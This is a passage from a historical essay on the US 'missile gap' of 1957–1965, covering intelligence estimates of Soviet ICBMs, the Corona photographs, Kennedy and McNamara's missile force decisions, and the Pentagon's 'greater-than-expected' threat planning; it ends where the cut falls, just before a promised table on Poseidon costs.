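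By September 1961 the analysts could separate the old missile, the SS-6, from the new ones. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the fullest published text of that month's estimate, reports that the Soviets had attempted 39 launches since January. Thirteen used the SS-6 or the space booster based on it, and twelve of those were generally successful. The other 26 used new vehicles, and about half failed. The SS-6 had not become less reliable; the Soviets were testing its successors. The analysts now recognized that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy few SS-6s.

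The CIA also had a spy, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. He made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a report dated 16 May, he described the missile gap as a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a great ICBM force when there was practically nothing. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy was working toward that goal.

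Penkovsky's report had surprisingly little effect on the next estimate. In a footnote to the June annex, the CIA and its partners cited a clandestine report that several senior Soviet missile officers considered talk of "hundreds" of ICBMs "idle talk" for the present. They did not name the source, but it was very probably Penkovsky, because the content closely matches his report. The agencies kept a much higher number in the annex's main text.

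The CIA had reason to be cautious about Penkovsky's account. He was passing on what other officers had told him, and the agency had been dealing with him in person for only a few weeks. A Soviet government that wanted to hide a large force might have sent someone to deny it existed. His account became much more persuasive once photographs and the test record supported it. But when the first report came in, Inlow recognized how little evidence the CIA had against it. After three years of urgent collection, he said, the evidence on production, deployment and training "really hadn't been much".

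### June and September 1961

In the NIE of 7 June 1961, the CIA and most of the other agencies still could not say whether they had found so few missiles because their coverage was poor and Soviet security was good, or because the Soviets had not deployed many. They estimated 50 to 100 operational launchers, which would probably mean 10 to 15 complexes. They thought the evidence for two to four of these complexes was reasonably good. They based most of the rest of the estimate on their sense of the program's pace and their judgment of how much they had probably missed.

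In their June dissents, the agencies drew different conclusions from the same lack of evidence. The Army and Navy estimated "a few" launchers, arguing that SS-6 sites were such large undertakings that American intelligence would have noticed a substantial program. The Air Force estimated at least 120, because it expected to find no more than a small part of a program that the Soviets were concealing so carefully. The State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, estimated 75 to 125 but also wanted the NIE to give the largest force consistent with the evidence, which he put at 200. He thought that a policymaker who saw only the probable range would not know whether he could rule out a much larger force.

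| ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June estimate, majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June, State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September estimate, majority | 10–25 (as of September) | – | 75–125 |
| September, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
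| Later count | 4 | 38 | 91 |

Between the two estimates, the agencies identified three ICBM complexes for certain: Yur'ya, Yoshkar-Ola and Verkhnyaya Salda. All three were still under construction, and their pads seemed to be for a newer missile than the SS-6. Yur'ya, the most advanced, would not be finished until early 1962. The agencies considered two other sites, Plesetsk and one near Kostroma, possible complexes.

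The Hyland panel met again in early September to consider the new evidence. Its members concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads, although as many as 50 might be in use or under construction. They judged this force inadequate for a first strike. In the NIE of 21 September, the agencies also put the upper limit at 25.

Coverage of half the likely areas could support such a large reduction because it would probably have revealed at least one complex if there were many. If the Soviets had ten operational complexes, as the June estimate held, and these were scattered at random over those areas, analysts with good photographs of half the ground would have about one chance in a thousand of missing all ten. They would have an even chance of missing a single complex. They had not confirmed any operational complex outside the test range, which was very unlikely if there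 were ten but unsurprising if there was one.

The Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM base, at Plesetsk. The agencies had long suspected it, but the 1961 photographs were too limited to confirm or exclude it, and analysts did not firmly identify it until a satellite photographed it again in 1962. The agencies had therefore come close to the right total before they confirmed the base. Even the Navy's intelligence chief, whose low estimates had been among the most accurate, thought the evidence pointed against ICBMs there.

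The calculation treats the missile locations as random, though a government trying to hide its missiles would choose the locations deliberately. But to hide the missiles from Corona, the Soviets would have had to know which areas the satellites had photographed well, and to start construction years earlier, before anyone could know where the gaps in coverage would be.

The photographs also showed about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads for medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union, where woods hid them from observers on the ground. This supported the agencies' June estimate of 250 to 300 operational launchers of this kind, and it showed that the cameras could find Soviet missile sites where there were many. The comparison with ICBMs was imperfect, because the medium-range sites lay in a fairly compact belt from the Baltic to Ukraine, while ICBMs could have been almost anywhere with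 a railway. Still, finding so many medium-range sites made it harder to blame poor photographs for the lack of ICBMs.

Covering whole regions could also reveal complexes in places the agencies had not suspected. Of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, had not been on the agencies' list of suspected sites. Spending years checking the sites on that list had therefore been a weaker test than it seemed.

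The September estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 for the Soviet missile force. The figure of four, which writers sometimes attribute to that estimate, is the number of launchers the CIA arrived at later, after analyzing the whole Soviet program of the 1960s. Day makes this distinction, writing that "we now know" there were only four. The two figures may also count slightly different things, because the low end of the September range included launchers at the Tyura Tam test range, which the Soviets could have used in a war. The September forecast for mid-1963 was even more accurate. The later count of 91 fell inside its range of 75 to 125, whereas every forecast in the June estimate had been too high.

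### The missiles that might still be hidden

The Air Force did not accept the September estimate. Its intelligence chief thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers. Three of his four reasons are public: the Soviets were still firing the SS-6, they could have adapted the new type of launch pad to it, and their aggressive foreign policy suggested they had a substantial force.

The point about launch pads was serious, because if the new complexes could fire the old missile, they might be ready sooner than the majority thought. The other agencies agreed that this was technically possible. But according to the State Department text, they thought the Soviets would have had to redesign much of the equipment for checking, handling, erecting and fueling the missile, and would have done so only if they had expected a long delay with its successor. The continued firings were weaker evidence, since the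 Soviets might have been using them for training or further development. The foreign policy argument was weaker still, because Khrushchev might threaten the West even if he only wanted people to think he had missiles.

In June the Air Force had defended its position in a way that made it very hard to refute. Its intelligence chief was studying about 20 additional areas as possible launch sites. He allowed that some might prove to be mistakes but was sure that others would turn up to replace them, so an empty site did not count against a large missile program. He also took Soviet secrecy as a sign of the program's importance, so the difficulty of finding any sites became evidence that the program was large.

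He was partly right, because the satellites found complexes that nobody had suspected. But these were unfinished, so they supported a forecast of more missiles in 1962 and 1963 rather than a high estimate for 1961. Although the Air Force dissented, it cut its own estimates substantially between June and September, from at least 120 launchers to about 50 for mid-1961 and from 550 to about 250 for mid-1963. After September its remaining argument relied heavily on what might be in territory the satellites had not yet photographed, and that territory was shrinking. According to Day, a satellite mission in late 1961 definitively proved that Siberia was not full of ICBMs.

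### Telling the public

Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, before the election, and Soviet missiles were among the subjects. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. Day uses Dulles's letter about the meeting to refute the story that Kennedy knew nothing of the intelligence until he took office. But Dulles could not have told Kennedy that no gap was coming, because the CIA was about to forecast 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961.

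Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was the first official in the new administration to deny the missile gap, and he did so by accident. In February 1961 he met reporters for what he thought was an off-the-record talk, and they asked what he was going to do about the gap. In *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview that the Boston broadcaster WGBH recorded long afterwards, he recalled answering that there was a gap, but in America's favor. The reporters rushed out to file their stories, and some Republicans, perhaps jokingly, called for the election to be held again.

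McNamara was right, but he made his claim well before the intelligence supported it. He recalled that his view had matched the CIA's and differed from the Air Force's. Yet the CIA's forecast of 150 missiles still stood, and the agency was still reconsidering it in its briefing notes of 8 May. His claim was much better supported as a statement about nuclear forces as a whole. He recalled about 6,000 American strategic warheads against 300 Soviet ones, and said that missiles made up only a small part of either force. By those figures, the Soviets could have led in ICBMs and still been far behind overall.

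The September estimate was secret, but four days later, on 25 September, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported its main conclusion in the *Washington Post*. Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, wrote that the government had cut its maximum figure for Soviet ICBMs from around 200 to well under 50. He added that this was not nearly enough for the Soviets to consider a surprise attack.

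The deliberate announcement came on 21 October 1961, in a speech by Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia (listed in the CIA's archive as Gilpatric, 1961, *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*). According to magazine excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, the State Department and Kennedy had approved the speech. A news report reproduced in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* said Gilpatric warned that American retaliation would make a Soviet attack "an act of self-destruction", and added that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

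The administration had reason to speak up that autumn because Khrushchev was putting pressure on the Western position in Berlin, and his threats were more frightening if people believed in his missiles. Gilpatric confirmed in an interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, 1986, American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that the speech was connected with Berlin and with discussions among the NATO allies. He could tell his audience that the United States had seen behind the Iron Curtain, but Corona was still secret, so they had to take his word for it.

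## Did the missile gap make American forces larger?

Before Sputnik, the United States planned an initial force of 80 ICBMs. Ten years later it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Politicians who believed in the missile gap had demanded more missiles, but the government also had other reasons to build them, and it approved many of the missiles after its own analysts had stopped believing in the gap.

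### From a secret report to a campaign promise

The Gaither committee's report was secret, but the *Washington Post* printed its main conclusions in December 1957. The Air Force soon adopted the committee's figure of 600 ICBMs. In the U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), a memo to the Defense Department, Brigadier General Charles McCorkle listed the committee's recommendation first among the considerations behind the service's plan. The plan called for 600 missiles by mid-1964: 90 Atlas, 110 Titan and 400 Minuteman. Atlas and Titan, the first American ICBMs, were complex and expensive. Minuteman was to be a simpler, cheaper missile with solid fuel, but the Air Force did not yet have a budget for it.

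McCorkle called the total a firm requirement but was willing to change the mix of missiles. This suggests he did not work out the total from a list of targets, because the missiles had warheads of different sizes and a planner would need a different number of each. He mentioned the targets but gave no figures for them.

Claims of a missile gap reached Congress partly through Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which stood to gain from a larger Atlas program. Lanphier suspected the CIA of missing Soviet missile tests and told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force for whom he had once worked. In August 1958 Symington raised these suspicions with Allen Dulles and then with Eisenhower. When Gates presented lower Soviet figures to Congress in January 1960, Symington accused the administration of manipulating the intelligence to balance the budget. Some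 Air Force generals also supported the critics. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the service's missile programs, blamed the gap on past failures to make decisions, according to *Investigation of Key Aspects of Space, Missiles and Other Defense Programs*, a congressional document in the CIA's archive.

Kennedy had spoken about the missile gap in the Senate in August 1958, and in 1960 he campaigned on speeding up Minuteman and the Polaris submarine. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, cites later studies that found Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers". But the CIA's numbers also implied a gap. In August 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, when the United States turned out to have 42. Kennedy's choice between the Air Force and CIA forecasts mattered more for later years, for which they differed much more. Day thinks Kennedy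 could legitimately side with the Air Force while so much Soviet territory remained unphotographed. By the time satellites settled the question, he had already promised more missiles and started to buy them.

### What Eisenhower had already planned

Eisenhower refused to start a crash program. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported him against his own service. The Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Poole, 2000), credits the administration with countering the danger "without resorting to massive expenditures".

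The Air Force request most directly tied to the gap largely failed. In early 1959 the government planned to have 90 Atlas and 110 Titan missiles by mid-1963, the same numbers as in McCorkle's memo. According to Time's *Atlas at the Gap*, Air Force missile officers wanted to add 200 Atlases, at a cost of about $2.5 billion over four years, to cover the period when Defense Secretary McElroy expected the Soviets to lead by three to one. McElroy preferred to rely on bombers, aircraft carriers, submarines and a small ICBM force until Minuteman arrived in quantity around 1964. Even General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said he wanted to hear the case for more ICBMs from the people who would use them rather than the man making them. By July 1961 the government had programmed 126 Atlases, well short of the 290 the missile officers had wanted.

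Yet American plans grew proportionally more under Eisenhower than under Kennedy. By January 1961 Eisenhower's government was planning more than 200 Atlas and Titan missiles, about 540 Minutemen and 19 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. Sputnik and the Gaither committee probably sped up this growth, since the Air Force cited the committee when it asked for the first Minuteman funding. But Minuteman would have appealed to any president, since by 1961 the Pentagon expected a Titan to cost about four times as much to buy and operate.

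### Kennedy's increases

In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (28 March 1961), Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29. He wanted all 29 at sea two months before the old program would have delivered its 19. He also replaced three planned squadrons of Minuteman missiles on railroad cars with three larger squadrons at fixed sites, and doubled Minuteman production capacity without committing himself to use it.

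Replacing three mobile squadrons with three fixed ones added only about 60 missiles. Each fixed squadron had 50 missiles, for a total of 150. Kennedy told Congress that the switch increased the number of missiles by about two-thirds, so the three mobile squadrons must have had about 90. The new total for the whole force was 600, so Eisenhower had planned about 540.

Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power* (1993), makes Kennedy's increase look much larger, because it says Eisenhower left plans for about 40 Atlases and six Polaris submarines. Those figures are close to the force in service in mid-1961, which was 36 Atlases and five submarines' worth of Polaris missiles. In his own message, Kennedy credited the earlier program with 19 submarines.

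| Plan | Atlas and Titan | Minuteman | Polaris missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Sputnik | 80 | – | – |
| Air Force goal for mid-1964, set in February 1958 | 200 | 400 | – |
| Eisenhower's last budget, January 1961 | over 200 | about 540 | 304 |
| Kennedy's message, March 1961 | over 200 | 600 | 464 |
| McNamara's plan for mid-1967, September 1961 | 231 | 1,000 | 656 |
| Plan for mid-1967, as of November 1965 | 54 | 1,000 | 656 |

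Kennedy did not justify the increases of March 1961 by the Soviet lead. He told Congress that deterrence did not depend on a simple comparison of missiles. McNamara had taken the same view a few weeks earlier in his budget review, which the State Department later published. He listed weaknesses in the American forces themselves. Perhaps the most fundamental, he thought, was their inflexibility, because they were vulnerable and the president might have to commit them before he knew much about the attack. The loss of about a dozen sites could cut off all high-level command, and the bombers were concentrated on about 60 unprotected bases, with only a third of them ready to take off within 15 minutes. The choice of weapons suggests that the worry about vulnerability was genuine, and not just a respectable reason for keeping a campaign promise. Kennedy spent most of the money on submarines, which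 the Soviets could not find, whereas a president who only wanted to catch up in ICBMs would have bought more Atlases.

The bombers were vulnerable, but the problem was less urgent than it seemed. Four Soviet launchers could not have destroyed 60 bomber bases in 1961, but the 224 they had by mid-1965 might have. The United States would therefore have needed protected missiles even without a missile gap, though a few years later. Missiles also replaced some of the bombers. McNamara planned to reduce the bomber force from 1,720 aircraft in 1961 to 710 in 1967.

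### After September 1961

Most of the build-up beyond Eisenhower's last budget came after the gap disappeared from the agencies' estimates in September 1961, which suggests that fear of a Soviet lead was not the main reason for it. Kennedy added 220 Minuteman and Polaris missiles to that budget while the agencies were still forecasting a large Soviet force. By November 1961 the government had ordered 600 Minutemen and committed itself to 29 Polaris submarines. It later approved 400 more Minutemen and 12 more submarines, a further 592 missiles in all, which brought the total increase to 812.

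This comparison somewhat overstates Eisenhower's restraint, because his budget covered orders only up to mid-1962, and he or a Republican successor would probably have ordered more missiles later. Still, a mistaken belief about how many missiles the Soviets had does not explain the 592.

McNamara set out his plan in a memo dated 23 September 1961, two days after the intelligence agencies' new estimate (McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). He credited the Soviets with 25 to 50 launchers, although that estimate was 10 to 25. He recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967 and 1,200 by mid-1969, including 100 on railroad cars.

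Within weeks, Kennedy's senior advisers were questioning the size of the proposed force. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports the views of a group that included the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. McNamara's analysis had convinced all of them that the country did not need a larger force than he proposed. But most thought his force was already larger than anyone could justify "on purely military grounds", especially given the latest intelligence. They asked, for example, why 29 submarines threatening about 150 Soviet cities would not be enough.

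Kennedy did not adopt a smaller force. By mid-1965 the United States had 854 ICBMs and the Soviet Union an estimated 224, according to the Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965). The United States also had 464 missiles on submarines, compared with 120 to 140 for the Soviet Union, and 630 heavy bombers, compared with a little over 200. The department expected the growing Soviet force to reach 500 to 800 ICBMs by mid-1970, but kept its own planned total at 1,054.

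### Why a thousand?

One possible reason is that the Pentagon wanted to destroy Soviet missiles before they could be launched. McNamara's memo listed 1,200 to 1,700 targets for 1965, and the Soviet ICBM sites were the part of the list that depended most on intelligence. He allowed for 100 to 300 unprotected sites with two missiles each and 200 to 500 hardened sites with one each, which implied 400 to 1,100 ICBMs. By the department's later count, the Soviets had 146 launchers at unprotected sites and 78 in hardened silos in mid-1965. At two launchers per unprotected site, that makes about 150 targets, half of the 300 at the low end of McNamara's range.

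The high estimates therefore added to the target list, but the extra missiles could do little about the hardened sites on it. Using middling assumptions, McNamara calculated that his force for 1967 would destroy only 7 percent of those sites after a Soviet first strike, and that the much larger force the services wanted would destroy 25 percent. By contrast, he expected to destroy 82 percent of unprotected missile sites and 94 percent of bomber bases. A study known as WSEG-50 had concluded that 200 Polaris missiles would be enough to deter the Soviets. The wish to attack Soviet forces therefore helps explain why McNamara wanted any Minutemen, but not why he wanted a thousand.

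McNamara later gave a different explanation in his interview with WGBH. He recalled that Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had thought about 400 missiles would be enough, and conceded that Kaysen "may well have been right". But he said that new missiles took five to seven years to design, build and deploy, and that a defense secretary had to prepare for the "most probable worst case" at the end of that time.

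This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1961. By then Minuteman's designers had done much of their work. Once the factories could produce more than 60 missiles a month, he expected that adding new ones in protected silos would take about 26 months. He was confident that he would discover any unexpectedly large Soviet program in time to respond. The spare factory capacity therefore already insured against a larger Soviet force, yet he also bought several hundred extra missiles.

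Another explanation is bargaining, since a thousand missiles looked restrained next to what the Air Force wanted. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels*, a leading history of the program, stresses politics over strategic calculation, and Shapley relies heavily on Ball. In July 1961 the Air Force asked for 3,190 long-range missiles in addition to its Atlases. By the fall it had cut its request to between 1,700 and 1,900 Minutemen. In 1962 the head of SAC told Kennedy that he eventually wanted 10,000.

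Smith pointed out in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* that the services had stated their requests generously because they expected to negotiate. He thought that McNamara might have set up a "straw man" by comparing his plan with each service's separate request. The Joint Chiefs had since agreed on a joint request, which included 300 fixed Minutemen for the next budget, while the Air Force had wanted 600 and McNamara asked for 100. McNamara listed the joint request but did not compare his force with it. The comparison with the separate requests helped him resist the Air Force, but it could not show whether his own number was too high.

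Congress probably set the lower limit on force size. According to Shapley, McNamara said at a White House meeting in the fall of 1961 that a thousand Minutemen was "the lowest I can go and still get it past Congress". She also writes that early that year an official advised him to ask for seven more Polaris submarines and, when asked why seven, said that the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee wanted that number.

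This explanation fits the timing better than the others. Intelligence analysts could correct a secret estimate in a few months, but voters and members of Congress had been hearing for four years that the country needed more missiles. Kennedy's advisers warned him in November 1961 of a widespread belief that security required "ever-increasing strategic missile forces and airpower". The claim of a missile gap had helped create that belief, so it could still affect the budget after the agencies had disproved it.

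McNamara may have had more choice than he claimed. When Congress voted more money than he wanted for a new bomber, the B-70, he refused to spend it, and Kennedy backed him. He might have won a similar fight over Minuteman, though probably not both fights at once, because cutting missiles while holding back the Air Force's favorite bomber would have given his opponents a much better case.

Production momentum seems to have mattered less. In August 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor, wrote that it was important to keep a Minuteman production base (Lemnitzer, in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*). But McNamara could keep the factories busy without enlarging the force. His 1963 plans called for buying almost 300 improved Minutemen in fiscal 1965, mostly to replace older ones, while the budget for that year would add only 50 missiles to the approved force.

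### The argument over the last missiles

By late 1963 the government had approved 950 Minutemen, and McNamara was still aiming for 1,200. On 9 December the budget director, Kermit Gordon, told President Johnson that the need for any beyond 950 was "questionable" (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*).

Gordon used McNamara's own analysis. The Pentagon's main test was now whether American forces could absorb a first strike and still kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. McNamara's staff had calculated what forces of different sizes could do in 1969.

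| Minutemen in the force | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

In the expected case, Polaris and the bombers could pass the test without any Minutemen. In the pessimistic case, 950 Minutemen fell one percentage point short and 1,000 just passed. The analysis therefore strongly supports the final number of 1,000, but McNamara had named it at the White House two years earlier. Either the political minimum happened to match the military one, or the standard was influenced by the force the government already expected to have.

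The case for more than 950 missiles was stronger if their purpose was to limit damage to the United States and its allies. In another memo, on 22 November, Smith noted that by the Pentagon's figures, 450 additional Minutemen would cost $2.7 billion and might save 45 million American and West European lives in a war that the United States began (Smith, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*). That was about $60 per life. Smith wondered whether it was absurd to set force requirements this way, and he did not claim that the figures justified any particular number of missiles.

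Gordon's proposal was milder than his argument. He wanted to delay some deployments, saving $571 million in the 1965 budget, but keep the goal of 1,200 for the time being. He listed three objections he expected: uncertainty about the Soviets, McNamara's earlier cuts to the Air Force's requests, and the difficulty of persuading Congress and the public to accept the first budget without a further strategic build-up. Smith had also worried about how a cutback would look in an election year.

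Gordon did not get the delay he wanted. The 854 ICBMs of mid-1965 included the 800 Minutemen McNamara had proposed, not Gordon's 750. But about a year after Gordon's memo, McNamara gave up the goal of 1,200 Minutemen and settled on 1,000.

### If the estimate had been lower

A correct estimate would probably have made the most difference in 1957 and 1958. Without a forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, the Gaither committee would have had less reason to recommend 600 American ones, and the Air Force could not have used that figure to support its plan. The United States might have built fewer Atlases and Titans, which were costly and of which the Pentagon had retired all but 54 by 1965. Minuteman and Polaris would probably have gone ahead more slowly.

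A lower estimate in early 1961 would have come too late to keep the missile gap out of the 1960 campaign. It might have persuaded Kennedy to keep building submarines at the old rate, since the bombers would have been in less danger until the submarines were ready. It would have had little effect on his decision about Minuteman, because he added so few of those missiles that spring.

The lower estimate of September 1961 did have some effect. McNamara had justified the Minutemen on railroad cars partly as a hedge against being heavily outnumbered in ICBMs, and had promised to reconsider them if the danger did not appear. The United States never deployed them, and it ordered new missiles more slowly than before. But to go as low as Kaysen's 400, Kennedy would have had to cancel 200 Minutemen already on order and explain to Congress why the country no longer needed them, less than a year after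 he had asked for more.

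## How does planning against a greater-than-expected threat work?

By November 1965, McNamara had already approved 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. These could cope with the Soviet missiles that American intelligence expected, so the expected threat didn't justify buying more. In his yearly memorandum to President Johnson, he therefore asked what would happen if the Soviets built something much more dangerous, which he called a "higher than expected" threat. By 1968 the Pentagon was calling it a "greater-than-expected" threat, abbreviated GTE.

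During the missile gap, officials had treated a figure for what the Soviets could build as a forecast of what they would build. McNamara separated the two in the Defense Department memorandum dated 1 November. He left the NIE unchanged, described a second, far stronger Soviet force that he said he did not expect the Soviets to build, and tested American forces against both that force and the one in the NIE. This let him add caution in the plan, where the president could see what it cost, without altering the estimate.

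### The task and the expected threat

McNamara first defined the forces' task as assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing a first strike. He insisted that the country must have it "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". He expressed the task as a weight of payload that had to reach the Soviet Union. That figure is still secret, but elsewhere in the memorandum he used the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads delivered to Soviet cities. Because the targets were cities, a larger Soviet force could raise the requirement only by reducing the shares of American weapons that survived a first strike and penetrated Soviet defenses.

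He then tested the planned forces against the Soviet force in the NIE. He assumed the Soviets would strike first, by surprise, and aim all their available missiles at American strategic forces. Even so, more than half of the American force of 1970 would survive, and the missiles alone could carry out the task.

This test was already fairly pessimistic, and it became routine. In *Letter From Secretary of Defense Clifford* (1968), McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, explained that Pentagon analysts took the upper end of the intelligence range for each part of the Soviet force and combined these high estimates. The combination is less likely than any one of its parts. If the Soviets had a one-in-five chance of reaching each of the upper figures for ICBMs, submarine missiles and defenses, and the three were independent, the chance of reaching all three would be one in 125. But the three were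 connected. A very ambitious Soviet government might increase all of them together, while one with a limited budget would have to choose among them.

The analysts also calculated what would happen if a major part of the American force failed. In 1965 McNamara considered a hypothetical missile force just large enough for its task and calculated the cost of insuring against the missiles performing worse than planned. The costs in the table are probably in billions of dollars.

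| Missile effectiveness, as a share of the planned value | Cost of insuring with more missiles | Cost of insuring with B-52 bombers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 5.3 |

Two simple formulas reproduce these figures. More missiles cost about 3 × (1/*e* − 1) and bombers cost about 6.6 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the missiles' effectiveness. The two costs are equal when *e* is 3 ÷ 6.6, or about 0.45, which fits McNamara's statement that bombers were the better insurance only below about 50 percent. The missile cost climbs steeply as effectiveness falls because the additional missiles would have the same fault as the old ones, so the country would need still more to make up for their failures. Bombers would not have that fault, which is why a different kind of weapon is better insurance against a failure that affects every weapon of one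 kind.

The United States already had a good deal of this insurance. McNamara thought the newer B-52s could carry out the whole task against the Soviet air defenses of 1965 even if every missile failed.

### Designing a threat that would work

After finding that the forces passed, the analysts worked backwards from failure, looking for a Soviet force that would cause it. Clifford described the result as "a threat specifically designed to take away our deterrent capability".

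In 1965, U.S. planners built up the hypothetical threat in stages, starting with 800 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1972 and pessimistic assumptions about the reliability, explosive power and accuracy of Soviet weapons. This force could not prevent the United States from destroying the Soviet Union in retaliation. But the exercise also showed that, even without exotic weapons, the Soviets might disable more than 500 Minuteman missiles in 1968 by attacking the underground centers from which crews launched them. McNamara had already approved money for an aircraft that could launch the missiles if the centers were destroyed, and the calculation showed why the aircraft was urgently needed.

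Next the planners assumed that the Soviets would have MIRVs, several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. They supposed that the Soviet force would level off at 650 ICBMs, with up to 15 warheads on each SS-9, the largest new Soviet missile. With 200 converted SS-9s, the Soviets would have as many as 3,000 warheads, or three for each Minuteman. If accurate enough, these warheads could destroy almost the whole land-based force. They could not destroy the submarines at sea, which could still carry out the task.

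Finally, the planners added a Soviet ABM system, a defense designed to shoot down incoming warheads. It would have 4,000 to 4,500 long-range interceptors, enough to engage 3,000 targets. The United States could have responded to an ABM system alone by fitting its missiles with penetration aids, such as clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. McNamara estimated that these would cost less than a tenth of what the Soviets would have to spend on the defense.

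The United States could therefore afford to counter either Soviet program alone, but the two together were much harder to deal with. The MIRVs would destroy most of the Minutemen, leaving the interceptors only the Polaris missiles to stop. McNamara's cost figures imply that about 300 of the 656 Polaris missiles, or 45 percent, would be at sea and working at any time. In mid-1972 those missiles would face 2,400 reliable interceptors, and even with several warheads each, they might not get enough payload through. On the planners' schedule, American forces would begin to fall short in mid-1971.

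### An American threat with Soviet markings

The planners based most of the hypothetical Soviet force on technology the United States was developing. McNamara said openly that recent American progress worried him because the Soviets might duplicate it. He assumed that they would have MIRVs on the same date the United States expected to have its own, improve their accuracy on the American schedule, and build the type of interceptor the United States was developing.

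He had no evidence that the Soviets were developing MIRVs. He had also seen little Soviet work on penetration aids, which he thought would logically come first. But he believed they were developing a long-range interceptor, and they were building what was probably an ABM system around Moscow.

Planners had some reason to base their estimates of future Soviet weapons on American technology. American engineers had shown that MIRVs were feasible, and in 1965 they probably knew more about what was possible than analysts studying overhead photographs of Soviet factories. But this approach also means that a country's own inventions raise its force requirements. Once American engineers had made progress on a weapon, planners could assume the Soviets would have it a few years later and ask for something to counter it.

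The assumption about accuracy mattered a great deal. Under a standard approximation, a warhead that can destroy a silo from a distance *R* has a probability of 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²) of destroying it, where *C* is the distance from the aiming point within which half the warheads land. For 1970, the planners generally assumed a *C* of half a nautical mile, or about 3,040 feet, for the SS-9 and 1,200 feet for the most dangerous MIRVs. Suppose that *R* is also 1,200 feet (an invented figure) and that every warhead works. One warhead then has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo at the better accuracy and about a 10 percent chance at the worse one. If the Soviets aim three warheads at each silo, 12.5 percent of the Minutemen survive at the better accuracy and about 72 percent at the worse one.

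The planners could not settle by observation how large the imagined force should be, and a year later they changed it considerably. In his 1966 memorandum, *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, McNamara used a later and smaller MIRV program. The new figures are by fiscal year, which then ended in June, so they are roughly comparable with the mid-year figures of 1965.

| | Mid-1969 | Mid-1970 | Mid-1971 | Mid-1972 | Mid-1973 |
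|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-9s with MIRVs, 1965 version | 25 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Their warheads, at up to 15 each | 375 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| SS-9s with MIRVs, 1966 version | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Their warheads, at 6 each | 0 | 0 | 300 | 600 | 900 |

The planners cut the number of imagined Soviet warheads for mid-1972 by 80 percent. Another year without a sign of a Soviet MIRV was a good reason to delay the imagined program, but it hardly explains why each missile should carry six warheads instead of 15. Meanwhile, the planners enlarged the imagined ABM system, giving the Soviets 2,475 reliable long-range interceptors in mid-1972 and adding 1,800 short-range ones.

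Planners also had to decide where to stop, since they could always imagine a worse threat. McNamara called the combination of MIRVs and a large ABM system the "worst case against which we should hedge now". He conceded that more extreme threats were possible but thought them too unlikely to justify further action, given the state of Soviet technology and the cost. Even the threat he chose would have cost the Soviets about $30 billion over five years, raising their spending on strategic forces by about 40 percent. He added that spending the money this way would leave the Soviets with a weak ability to retaliate.

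Cost was one of the few limits on the threats planners could assume. It was useful because it ruled out forces the Soviets could not afford, but it still allowed for very large ones, since the Soviets could have chosen to spend 40 percent more.

### The Poseidon calculation

McNamara next compared the weapons that might restore the American force. Poseidon, a new missile for the existing Polaris submarines, would carry a payload of 3,000 pounds instead of 1,100. The Air Force preferred a large new land-based missile, the Improved Capability Missile. The table shows what each thousand pounds of payload would cost over ten years.

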